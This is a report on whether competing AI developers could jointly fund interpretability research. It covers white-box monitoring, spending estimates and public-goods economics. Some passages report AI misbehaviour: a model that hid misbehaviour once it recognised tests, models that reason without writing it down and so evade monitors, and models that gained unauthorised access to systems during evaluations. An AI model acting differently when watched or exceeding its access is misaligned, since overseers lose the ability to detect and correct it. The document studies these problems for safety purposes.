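# Joint funding of interpretability research by competing AI developers

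## Interpretability research and the meaning of "precompetitive"

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Under joint funding, frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, pay together for some of this research and share the results while still competing for customers. Chipmakers and drug companies have funded research this way for decades, but AI developers have so far done so only on a small scale.

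The argument for joint funding starts with the fact that when a developer publishes an interpretability technique, it bears the whole cost but its rivals can use the technique immediately. Scaling investment, the money spent on the chips, data centres, training runs and staff that make models more capable, mostly benefits the developer that spends it. Developers spend far more on scaling than on interpretability. Whether a joint fund could narrow that gap depends first on what interpretability research produces and how much of it rivals would agree to share.

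### Weights and activations

A language model contains a very large set of numbers called weights, which are learned in training and then stay fixed, whatever a user types. Each weight determines how strongly one unit of the network acts on another. Activations are the numbers the network computes anew for each piece of text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out.

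Developers don't write a model's weights by hand, so nobody knows in advance what any of them does. Interpretability researchers try to find out which patterns of activation stand for which concepts, and which weights carry out which step of a computation. They need white-box access, which is permission to inspect a model's weights and activations as well as its inputs and outputs. A developer has this access to its own models, but outsiders mostly have it only for open models, whose makers have published the weights.

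The most ambitious aim is to read a network as a programmer reads code. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why this is hard. On the usual account, a network represents more concepts than it has units by packing them on top of one another, which researchers call superposition, so a single unit takes part in several unrelated computations. Researchers can train a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activations as a short sum of cleaner components, called features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. But the connections between features get tangled too. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the connections that the weights imply went unused across millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) because the features at either end were never active together. Someone reading those weights would infer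 a mechanism that plays no part in what the model does. Turner and colleagues trained a single-layer network to have a model small enough to analyze in detail.

### Tracing a cause and watching a model at work

Useful results do not have to wait for a full account. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, took 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered without a mistake. When they added to each a sentence announcing a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Inside the network they found features that respond to harm interacting with features for refusal, in a way that stopped information about the correct option from getting through. Suppressing one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, which is decent evidence that they had found a cause and not a by-product. (The team offers these notes as preliminary, closer to a talk at a lab meeting than to a finished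 paper.)

In a second case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied a tool that turns activations into sentences. In the Russian case, the sentences repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was "really" Russian. This led the team to check the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers in the original language. A developer that knows this can repair the data instead of guessing at the cause from the Russian answers alone.

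The tool uses two copies of the model. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* and writes a text *z*. The reconstructor receives only *z* and produces a rebuilt activation, AR(*z*). Training adjusts both copies to minimise the average squared error, ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖². The team measures success as 1 minus the ratio of this error to the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 means no better than that guess and 1 means a perfect rebuild. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8. This objective does not reward text for being true, or even readable, which matters for how far anyone can trust the tool. The text stays readable because the team first trains both copies on ordinary summaries and adds a penalty during later training.

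Developers can use white-box access to monitor a model while it runs. They already monitor models by reading their outputs and the reasoning they write before answering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a growing concern at Anthropic that this will become less informative, since more capable models can do more without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A white-box monitor reads the model's activations instead. One kind that takes little compute is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recognise one pattern in the activations.

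Tests before release have a similar problem. When Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4.5 through its existing alignment tests, the rate of misbehaviour dropped to 0%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that tracked this recognition and subtracted it, and misbehaviour reappeared at roughly 8%, a rate they could not have found just by reading the model's answers.

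### The field in December 2026

Nanda and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, used the Sonnet case to explain why their team had changed course. In December 2025 they announced that it was no longer trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead choose problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on concrete tasks, such as extracting a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. Disappointment with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. The team had spent much of 2024 on them and had improved their standard scores, but could not say how useful a better score was. In the Sonnet case, the direction that worked came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in the five years to 2025, but Nanda considered its most ambitious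 vision "probably dead", according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview that year.

Anthropic's team has made a similar shift. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks, but over the past year had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Security incidents were part of the pressure for this change. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, reported in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, and another that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Investigators of such incidents want to know why the model acted as it did, and its written output is often not enough to tell them.

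Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and published tests of natural language autoencoders help explain why. The tools' explanations can include invented details, such as a king whom a passage about a historical dynasty never mentions. Anyone can catch that error by checking the passage, but claims about the model's internal reasoning can't be checked this way, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they have no ground truth for what a model "believes". They look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and then seek confirmation by another method, which is practical for an investigator with days to spend but much less so for a monitor that has to assess a conversation in seconds.

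The success rates are also modest, despite a large improvement over other interpretability tools. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation and had an automated auditor try to find it. With the new tool and no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools. The new tool also takes a lot of computation because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. In May 2026, Anthropic judged it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

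One reader, commenting under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objected to the turn towards quick returns, arguing that important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have said beforehand what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes in small steps. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenges the technical pessimism itself, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one much-studied image model made sense to them, but 99% to 100% did after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds for frontier language models, the two teams moved away from fully reverse-engineering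 networks just as it was becoming easier.

The dispute matters in practice for joint funding. Anthropic's team still does basic science on how models think and generalise, but a single developer now has less reason to prioritise slow work towards a full account of networks than any other part of interpretability. Once published, the results of that work are also open to every competitor.

### Public goods, club goods and free riders

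Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether non-payers can be kept out. On a street of ten restaurants, the street lamps are a public good because one passer-by can use the light without leaving less for the next, and nobody can easily exclude anyone from it. A booking website that lists only the restaurants that pay a fee is a club good because members share it without using it up but can keep non-members out. If one restaurant hires a band to play on the pavement and the crowd fills the neighbours' tables as well, the neighbours receive a spillover. In research, a spillover is the benefit that one firm's work gives to other firms that did not pay for it. An owner who won't contribute to the lamps, knowing that they will light the door anyway, is free riding, which means benefiting from a shared good while leaving others to pay for it.

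Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A company that pays for safety cannot capture all of the benefit, and each company can wait for the others to pay, so total spending falls below what would be best for everyone. Their example of a club good is the academic journal, which is apt because the same interpretability result can be either kind of good. It is a public good if the firms that paid for it post it on a public website, and a club good if they share it only among themselves, as long as nobody leaks it.

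Precompetitive research is research whose results rivals are willing to share because they compete on what they later build with those results. Ten restaurants, for example, might jointly pay for an hourly count of passersby and then compete on their menus. The count is precompetitive only because the restaurants agree to share it. If one owner comes to believe that opening at the right hour is what wins customers, that owner will commission the same count privately and keep the figures. Firms decide which parts of a technology are precompetitive, and they can change that decision when they change their minds about where their advantage lies.

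### Five layers of output

Interpretability research produces methods, software tools, computing infrastructure with open models to study, benchmarks, and findings about particular private models. Sharing these five kinds of output reveals very different amounts to competitors.

A developer that shares a training procedure or a way of testing a hypothesis reveals almost nothing about the models it has built. Staff of rival firms already work on methods together. Researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with academics and staff of independent research groups. Secrecy might not last long in any case. While Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were preparing their paper, they learned that another researcher, Chalnev, had independently arrived at a closely related design. However, a developer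 would have a commercial reason to keep a method secret if it also helped to make models more capable, an overlap that Blomquist and colleagues call the entanglement of safety and capability.

Software tools are about as easy to share, provided that they run on open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" for reading out the concepts that a network represents at its middle layers. The new version builds on a lens published by Anthropic and incorporates an improvement from a variant that had appeared separately. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code, the trained lenses and a demonstration on an open model. Code that a developer has built into its own training systems is harder to share, because it would show outsiders how those systems work.

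Sharing computing infrastructure and open models raises little concern about secrecy, since anyone can already download the models. But a processor running one team's experiment is unavailable to others, so the members of a joint facility would need rules for rationing computing time as well as for paying for it. Open models also limit the research, because they may not show the behaviour that worries a frontier developer. Nanda and colleagues thought Sonnet 4.5 was worth studying because it showed severe test-awareness in practice.

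A benchmark is a common test for comparing different tools, and the hidden-motivation audit is a good example. Rivals could share such a test freely if its builders started from an open model. Anthropic started from Claude Haiku 3.5, and another firm would need access to the weights to try its own white-box tools on that model. Firms might also be more willing to share a test than their scores on it.

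Findings about one company's private model are the hardest to share because they can expose training data, design choices and weaknesses. For instance, anyone who had stolen the weights could use a finding that one feature or direction controls refusal to switch refusal off. Developers do publish some findings of this kind, such as the Russian answers, which revealed a fault in Anthropic's own training data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers unreleased models and has a section on the scope of its redactions. A company can therefore disclose part of what it finds and decide what to leave out. The turn towards near-term safety work makes this layer more important, because that work often begins with something the firm's own newest model has done. A joint fund could most easily pay for the other four layers, but much of what developers now urgently want to know concerns models they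 do not open to one another.

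## Spending on interpretability compared with spending on scaling

No frontier developer appears to publish its interpretability budget. Scaling investment is easier to measure, because listed technology companies report their capital expenditure every quarter, and Anthropic made its accounts public in October 2026 ahead of a planned stock-market listing. Any comparison must therefore set scaling figures from company accounts against a rough estimate of interpretability spending.

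### The cost of scaling

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, in this case mainly data centres and chips. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts five companies' planned capital expenditure for 2026 at as much as $828 billion. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) leaves out SpaceX and puts the total for the other four at $720 billion to $740 billion. Those four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

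A lot of this money has little to do with frontier models. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These developers' own compute bills are a better measure of scaling, but adding them to the capital expenditure would count the same chips twice, since Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

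Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total costs for 2025 at $9.7 billion. That figure comes from a news report of the company's "optimistic" projections from December 2025, which showed a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion. Research compute accounted for $4.1 billion and compute for serving customers about $2.7 billion, which leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

Spending on compute grew very quickly in 2026. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. Slightly more than half of that was compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the compute spending went on serving customers.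 Anthropic spent more on research compute in those six months than in all of 2025. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts its compute spending in the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

OpenAI's spending is even larger. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025.

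Research compute spending covers more than training bigger models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and basic research. They found the same pattern at two smaller Chinese developers, where final runs took 12% and 23% of research compute spending. The remainder presumably includes any compute used by interpretability teams, so a scaling figure based on research compute already contains a little of the interpretability spending it is compared with.

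If Anthropic's compute bill in the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches its third, its total for the year will be about $29 billion. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion brings the total to $79 billion. If half of that is for research, the two companies are spending roughly $40 billion a year on research compute. This excludes their research staff and all spending by Google, Meta and xAI.

### An estimate for interpretability

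The estimate below covers worldwide interpretability spending in 2026. It includes staff and compute at frontier developers, and the money that philanthropists, governments and investors put into interpretability elsewhere. It doesn't add the salaries paid from that outside money, because that would count the same money twice.

| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' staff | 100 people at $0.7m: $70m | 300 people at $1.5m: $450m |
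| Developers' compute | 10 chips per person at $1.50 an hour: $13m | 100 chips per person at $3 an hour: $788m |
| Philanthropic grants | $10m | $50m |
| Public programmes | $5m | $50m |
| Venture-funded companies | $20m | $150m |
| **Total** | **$118m** | **$1,488m** |

The head counts are assumptions, chosen to fit Nanda's 2025 remark that the whole field numbered in the hundreds and to allow for some growth since then.

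The cost per person has a slightly firmer basis. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's revenue per employee in May 2026 at roughly $14 million. Annualised revenue that spring was between $30 billion and $45 billion, which implies 2,100 to 3,200 employees. Dividing the company's $2.9 billion of non-compute costs in 2025 by those numbers gives $0.9 million to $1.4 million per employee. This estimate is crude because it divides 2025 costs by 2026 staff and includes offices and marketing. The low case is below this range because not all of the money is pay, and the high case is slightly above it because researchers may earn more than the average employee.

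The compute estimate multiplies the number of people by chips per person, the 8,760 hours in a year and the hourly price per chip. The prices are the ends of the range Denain and Wu use for renting one processor. The number of chips is a guess. In the high case, interpretability teams run 30,000 chips day and night, about 1% of the chips Epoch AI estimates OpenAI and Anthropic had between them at the end of 2025. That seems generous but not absurd for teams that train extra copies of large models to read their activations.

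The figures for outside funding are the weakest. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a philanthropic programme for academics and nonprofits but gives no budget. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, granted $36 million to the nonprofit Redwood Research. Redwood works on AI safety more broadly, so at most part of that grant could count here. Pooled funds such as the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project also cover much more than interpretability, as do most federal programmes. For venture-funded companies such as Goodfire, the table is meant to show annual spending rather than money raised.

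These figures can be checked against the number of researchers in the field. The low figure for outside money would support 175 people at $200,000 each, and the high figure would support about 625 at $400,000 each. Adding the developers' own teams gives a total of 275 to 925 researchers, which is consistent with "hundreds".

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor in September 2026 that he expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. This figure is much larger than those in the table, but it does not belong there because it is a modelled projection for giving to all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their stock-market listings. Stan points out the awkward consequence that independent scrutiny of frontier developers comes to depend on those companies' market value. A fall in that value would cut outside funding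 just when the developers were also looking for savings.

The high total is more than twelve times the low one. More than half of the high total is developers' compute, which outsiders know almost nothing about. Any developer could narrow the range a good deal by publishing the size of its interpretability team and the share of research compute the team uses.

### Dollars, returns and years

People who talk about the "gap" between interpretability and scaling may have any of three things in mind.

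The simplest comparison is a ratio of dollars. The $40 billion of research compute is between 27 and 340 times the estimate of interpretability spending, and the $828 billion of capital expenditure is between about 560 and 7,000 times the estimate. The research-compute ratio is more defensible, but even its lower end probably understates the imbalance, because it compares the whole world's interpretability spending with the research compute of two companies.

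But no version of the ratio shows how much developers ought to spend on each. That depends on the marginal return, which is the benefit from the next dollar in each use. A city spends far more on roads than on traffic lights, and it has no reason to make the two budgets equal. If the next million dollars would do more good in traffic lights than in roads, the city should move it, and keep moving money until the marginal returns are equal.

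A little algebra shows why that point is usually nowhere near equal spending. Suppose that each doubling of a budget brings the same extra benefit, however large the budget already is. The benefit of spending *I* on interpretability is then *a* ln *I*, and the benefit of spending *S* on scaling is *b* ln *S*. The marginal returns are *a*/*I* and *b*/*S*, and they are equal when *I*/*S* = *a*/*b*. If doubling the scaling budget is worth 50 times as much to society as doubling the interpretability budget, the right ratio of scaling to interpretability is 50 to 1. Now suppose that a developer captures all of the benefit of scaling but only a fifth of the benefit of interpretability, because the rest spills over to its rivals and the public. It will choose 250 to 1. Both ratios lie inside the range estimated above, so the estimate cannot tell a sensible allocation from one that is five times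 too low. (Anyone who thinks that scaling is itself dangerous would use a smaller *b*, and would want relatively more interpretability.)

Nobody has measured *a* or *b*, and the field's record suggests that returns vary enormously between projects. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 case, a single pair of prompts worked as well as sparse autoencoders, the method on which Google DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024. Doubling the interpretability budget that year might mostly have paid for more sparse autoencoders. The case for more money is stronger if some of it goes to approaches that the developers' own teams have dropped.

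The gap between interpretability and scaling can also be measured in years. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he would "bet strongly" on having an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. This check-up would have a high probability of finding a wide range of faults in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He also wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On these dates, the powerful systems would arrive three to nine years before the check-up. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

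Twenty months later, the forecast for AI itself is holding up well. OpenAI's agents have broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Claude models have gained unauthorised access to real computers during tests. Customers are also paying for the new abilities. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion. People can argue over whether this is a country of geniuses yet, but hardly anything has happened to push the forecast date back.

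Interpretability has also advanced, but not in the way Amodei expected. Much of the essay's optimism came from features and from circuits, the chains of features that carry out a computation. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would make the catalogue about 3% complete at best. Since then, teams at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have turned away from such complete accounts. Even with a tool that turns activations into text, Anthropic's automated auditor found the hidden motivation at most 15% of the time without the training data. That is far from reliably detecting most problems, and only about a year is left until the end of 2027. The longer forecast could still come true, since its earliest date is 2030, but some of the original reasons for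 believing it have weakened.

Money affects the time gap only indirectly. Doubling the budget does not halve the wait if each experiment depends on the result of the previous one. Slowing AI development can also shrink the gap. Amodei proposed export controls on chips partly for this reason, arguing that a lead of one or two years over China would let the United States and its allies use some of that time for interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

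### Researchers, chips and access

Anthropic, at least, has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had $131 billion on hand, out of $141 billion raised. The high estimate for the entire field is about 1% of that. Anthropic also plans to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It has other financial commitments, including roughly $800 billion for compute. Still, if a developer in this position spends little on interpretability, either it has chosen to or it cannot buy enough of something else the research needs.

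Experienced researchers are one candidate. If the field numbers in the hundreds, a new fund that tried to hire quickly would mostly recruit people who already do this work, and would push up their pay. It would compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn $6.5 million and $14 million in revenue per employee and can outbid any university. Training newcomers would enlarge the field more, but would take longer. Amodei urged scientists from other fields, especially neuroscientists, to join, arguing that data is much easier to collect from an artificial network than from a brain. The cost also depends heavily on where people work. At the costs per person assumed above, $100 million would fund about 67 to 143 people for a year at a frontier developer, or 250 to 500 elsewhere, excluding compute.

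Many interpretability questions need little compute, which is one reason Amodei thought the subject suited academics. Work on the largest models needs much more, and outsiders have to pay market prices for it. Epoch AI reports that the cost of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% by May 2026, so a fixed grant bought nearly a quarter less compute. Inside a developer, competition from other uses limits compute more than price does, because a chip that runs an interpretability experiment is not serving a customer or testing the next model. A manager may refuse a request for chips even when the company could easily afford it. A promise of chip-hours could therefore be worth more to a joint fund than the equivalent amount in dollars.

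Amodei's essay also said that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially, to gain a "unique advantage" in industries that pay extra for explanations of decisions, and told competitors who disliked this to invest more themselves. If that works, rivalry could raise spending without a joint fund. It would also give each developer a reason to keep its best tools private, and much of the research would stop being precompetitive.

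White-box access to frontier models is the hardest research input to buy, because only the developer can grant it. A university group with a large grant can rent chips and hire staff, but it has to study open models unless a developer gives it access. The academics and nonprofits that Schmidt Sciences supports are in this position, and the staff of a joint fund would be too if its members contributed only cash.

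## When joint funding raises research and when it lowers it

A joint fund does not always pay for more research than its members would separately. Members can still free-ride if each decides its own contribution, and an agreement to share results can weaken a firm's reason for doing the research. The economic models of these problems are too simple to predict a firm's budget, but they show which of a fund's rules matter most.

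### Voluntary contributions

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a group will usually pay too little for a good they all share, even when every member would be better off if they all paid more. To see how large the shortfall can be, suppose four developers pay into one interpretability budget of *G* million dollars and publish the results. Each firm gains 2*v*√*G* million dollars, where *v* = 10. A budget of $100 million is then worth $200 million to each firm, and quadrupling the budget only doubles that value.

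The next million dollars is worth $*v*/√*G* million to each firm. A firm that decides alone stops giving when *v*/√*G* falls to 1, so the budget stops at *G* = *v*² = $100 million. Another million at that point would be worth $4 million to the four firms together, but whichever firm paid for it would only get its money back. If the firms decided jointly, they would count all four gains and continue until 4*v*/√*G* = 1, which gives *G* = (4*v*)² = $1,600 million. With equal shares, each firm would then pay $400 million and gain $800 million, for a net gain of $400 million. If they decided separately and happened to split the $100 million equally, each firm's net gain would be $175 million.

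The sixteenfold difference depends heavily on the assumption of square-root benefits. With the logarithmic benefits used above to compare interpretability with scaling, the joint budget would be only four times the separate one.

The firms also need a way to hold each other to the larger budget. If one firm withdrew its $400 million while the others kept paying, it would lose only about $107 million of benefit. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists limited exposure as one condition that helps AI companies cooperate. A company has limited exposure if it loses little when it cooperates and the others don't. A fund could limit exposure by collecting dues in instalments and stopping collection when any member stops paying.

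If one firm values the research a little more than the others do, it pays for everything. Suppose its *v* is 12 while the others' stays at 10. It keeps giving until the budget reaches $144 million. At that point another million is worth only about $0.83 million to each of the others, so they give nothing. The firm that pays has a net gain of $144 million, while each of the others gains $240 million. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. Outsiders therefore can't infer much when one developer spends heavily on interpretability and its rivals spend little, because the rivals may value the results almost as much.

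The keen firm does better if it can commit first. Varian (1990) found in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* that when two contributors give one after the other, the total can be lower than if they gave simultaneously, but never higher. If the keen firm in the example announced that it would contribute nothing, and the others believed it, they would contribute $100 million between them. The keen firm would come out $240 million ahead instead of $144 million, and the budget would be $44 million smaller.

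### Grants and matching funds

In the example, a philanthropist's $50 million grant to the four firms' fund would add nothing to the total, because the firms stop giving when the fund reaches $100 million and would cut their own contributions by $50 million. Only a grant of more than $100 million would increase the total. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) proves a general result of this kind. A small redistribution of wealth among the people who contribute to a public good leaves the total unchanged, since those who gain give more and those who lose give less.

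Matching funds work better because they increase how much each firm's dollar adds to the budget. If the philanthropist gives a dollar for every dollar the firms give, a firm that pays $1 million adds $2 million to the budget. Each firm now keeps giving until 2*v*/√*G* = 1, which gives *G* = $400 million. The firms pay half of that, so their own spending doubles from $100 million to $200 million. To reach the joint optimum of $1,600 million with separate gifts, the philanthropist would have to give three dollars for every dollar the firms give, at a cost of $1,200 million.

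A match has to be new money to encourage more giving. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), a set of lecture notes, describes a government that funds its match from a budget it already planned to spend on the same good. When a household gives more, the government spends more on matching and equally less directly, so the total rises only by the household's own gift and the household has no more reason to give than before. A funder who moves an existing interpretability programme into a matching scheme could make the same mistake. The notes mention exceptions for people who enjoy giving for its own sake and people who benefit more from their own contributions than from other people's. The second exception probably applies to developers that contribute staff time, since their researchers learn things they can use on their own models.

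Firms can also match each other's contributions without outside money. In Varian's model, each of two contributors sets the rate at which it subsidises the other's gifts, and the only equilibrium produces the efficient amount. Two identical firms would each cover half of the other's costs. With four firms, a comparable rule would charge each firm a quarter of every extra dollar the fund spends. Each firm would then pay $250,000 of the next $1 million, and even a purely self-interested firm would want a budget of $1.6 billion.

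Equal dues work less well when firms value the research differently. The firm with *v* = 12 would want a fund of $2,304 million, while the others would still want $1,600 million. If dues were proportional to *v*, all four would agree on $1,764 million, but every firm would have a reason to understate how much it values the research. A fund would probably have to base dues on something observable, such as revenue, which tracks the value of the research only roughly.

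### Research that strengthens a rival

In the example so far, a firm loses nothing when its rivals benefit. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) adds competition for customers. Two firms sell the same product at a price of *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is their combined output. Firm 1's cost of producing one unit is *A* − *x*₁ − β*x*₂, where *x*₁ is its own research, *x*₂ is its rival's, and β is the share of each firm's research that spills over to the other. Firm 2's cost has the same form. A firm pays γ*x*²/2 for *x* units of research, so each additional unit costs more than the last. The firms choose their research first, then their output.

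Each firm chooses its research with the later competition in mind, so the solution starts from output. For given amounts of research, firm 1 produces

*q*₁ = ((*a* − *A*) + (2 − β)*x*₁ + (2β − 1)*x*₂) / 3*b*.

The last term in the bracket gives the main result, the effect of firm 2's research on firm 1. A unit of research by firm 2 lowers firm 2's cost by 1, which takes sales from firm 1. It also lowers firm 1's cost by β, which counts double because a firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's. The net effect is 2β − 1, so firm 1 gains from firm 2's research only if β is above one half.

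A firm that sets its research budget alone ignores this effect on the other firm. Two firms that set their budgets jointly take it into account, and so do more research if the effect is positive and less if it is negative. In equilibrium each firm does the following amount of research:

Separate decisions: *x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − β) / (4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

Joint decisions: *x* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + β) / (4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²)

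The formulas give the same answer when 2 − β = 1 + β, so the threshold is β = 0.5. The table uses *a* − *A* = 90, *b* = 1 and γ = 2 to show how much the choice matters on either side of it.

| Spillover β | Research per firm, separate decisions | Research per firm, joint decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23.7 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.8 | 15.8 | 28.1 |

Above the threshold, firms that decide on research jointly also produce more, so customers gain too. This holds only while the firms keep competing on sales. If they also set output jointly, they would do even more research at high β but produce less than if they cooperated on research alone.

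The spillover threshold above which joint decisions raise research is lower when products differ. *Strategic R&D Cooperatives* (Hinloopen, 1998) extends the model to firms that sell varieties of a product. If an extra unit of a rival's variety lowers a firm's price half as much as an extra unit of its own, the firm loses fewer customers when the rival makes progress, and joint decisions raise research once the spillover exceeds one quarter. Joint funding is therefore more likely to raise research among developers whose models suit different customers than among developers whose models are interchangeable.

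Nobody has measured the spillover rate, β, for interpretability. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggest that precompetitive, generic research spills over more than applied development because its results are harder to keep from rivals. By that reasoning, β is high for methods and open software tools and low for findings about one developer's private model. Joint budgeting should then raise spending on methods, but it could lower spending on work that gives its owner a competitive advantage. Publishing a method doesn't make β equal to 1, because a developer without a good interpretability team may get little out of it.

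The formulas are least reliable at high β, where they most favour cooperation. *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* (2000) argues that the 1988 model's validity is doubtful there because it builds in increasing returns. The model assumes that research becomes steeply more expensive as a laboratory does more of it, so the same money reduces costs more in total when the firms split it between two laboratories that share everything. But dividing a project in two does not usually make it cheaper. This assumption partly explains the 28.1 in the table, although the threshold of one half also appears in a model without it.

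### Joint ventures with and without joint budgets

That other model comes from Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang (1992), in which spillovers act on the money firms spend rather than on the cost reductions they achieve. They also treated sharing results in full and setting research budgets jointly as separate decisions, which people often conflate. Members of a joint venture, as they define it, always share their results but may or may not coordinate their budgets.

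They compared the arrangements by effective research, which is a firm's own research spending plus whatever it can use of its rivals'. For two firms that sell the same product, the ranking depends on a multiplier on what a firm gains from the next dollar of research. A firm's own cost reduction counts +2 and its rival's counts −1, for the same reason as before. Without full sharing, a dollar of research helps the firm itself by 1 and the rival by β, so the multiplier is 2 − β. Firms that set budgets jointly also count the effect on the rival, 2β − 1, which raises the multiplier to 1 + β. Under full sharing, β is 1.

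| Results | Budgets | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm keeps its own, but some leak | Separate | 2 − β |
| Each firm keeps its own, but some leak | Joint | 1 + β |
| Firms share everything | Separate | 1 |
| Firms share everything | Joint | 2 |

A higher multiplier means more effective research. The joint venture with coordinated funding produces the most, with a multiplier of 2, and the joint venture with separate funding produces the least, with a multiplier of 1. The arrangements without full sharing fall between them for any β between 0 and 1. When firms in a joint venture fund research separately, each dollar a firm spends lowers its rival's costs as much as its own, so the spending gives it no advantage, and it can use whatever research the rival pays for. Coordinated funding raises research because the firms set their budgets according to the benefit to both.

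*SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) applies this result to SEMATECH, the chipmakers' manufacturing consortium. SEMATECH would have reduced effective research in the industry if each member had contributed what it liked, but increased it if the members had jointly chosen and funded the research that was best for the industry as a whole. For AI developers, this means a pledge to publish interpretability results could reduce that research unless it came with a commitment on budgets.

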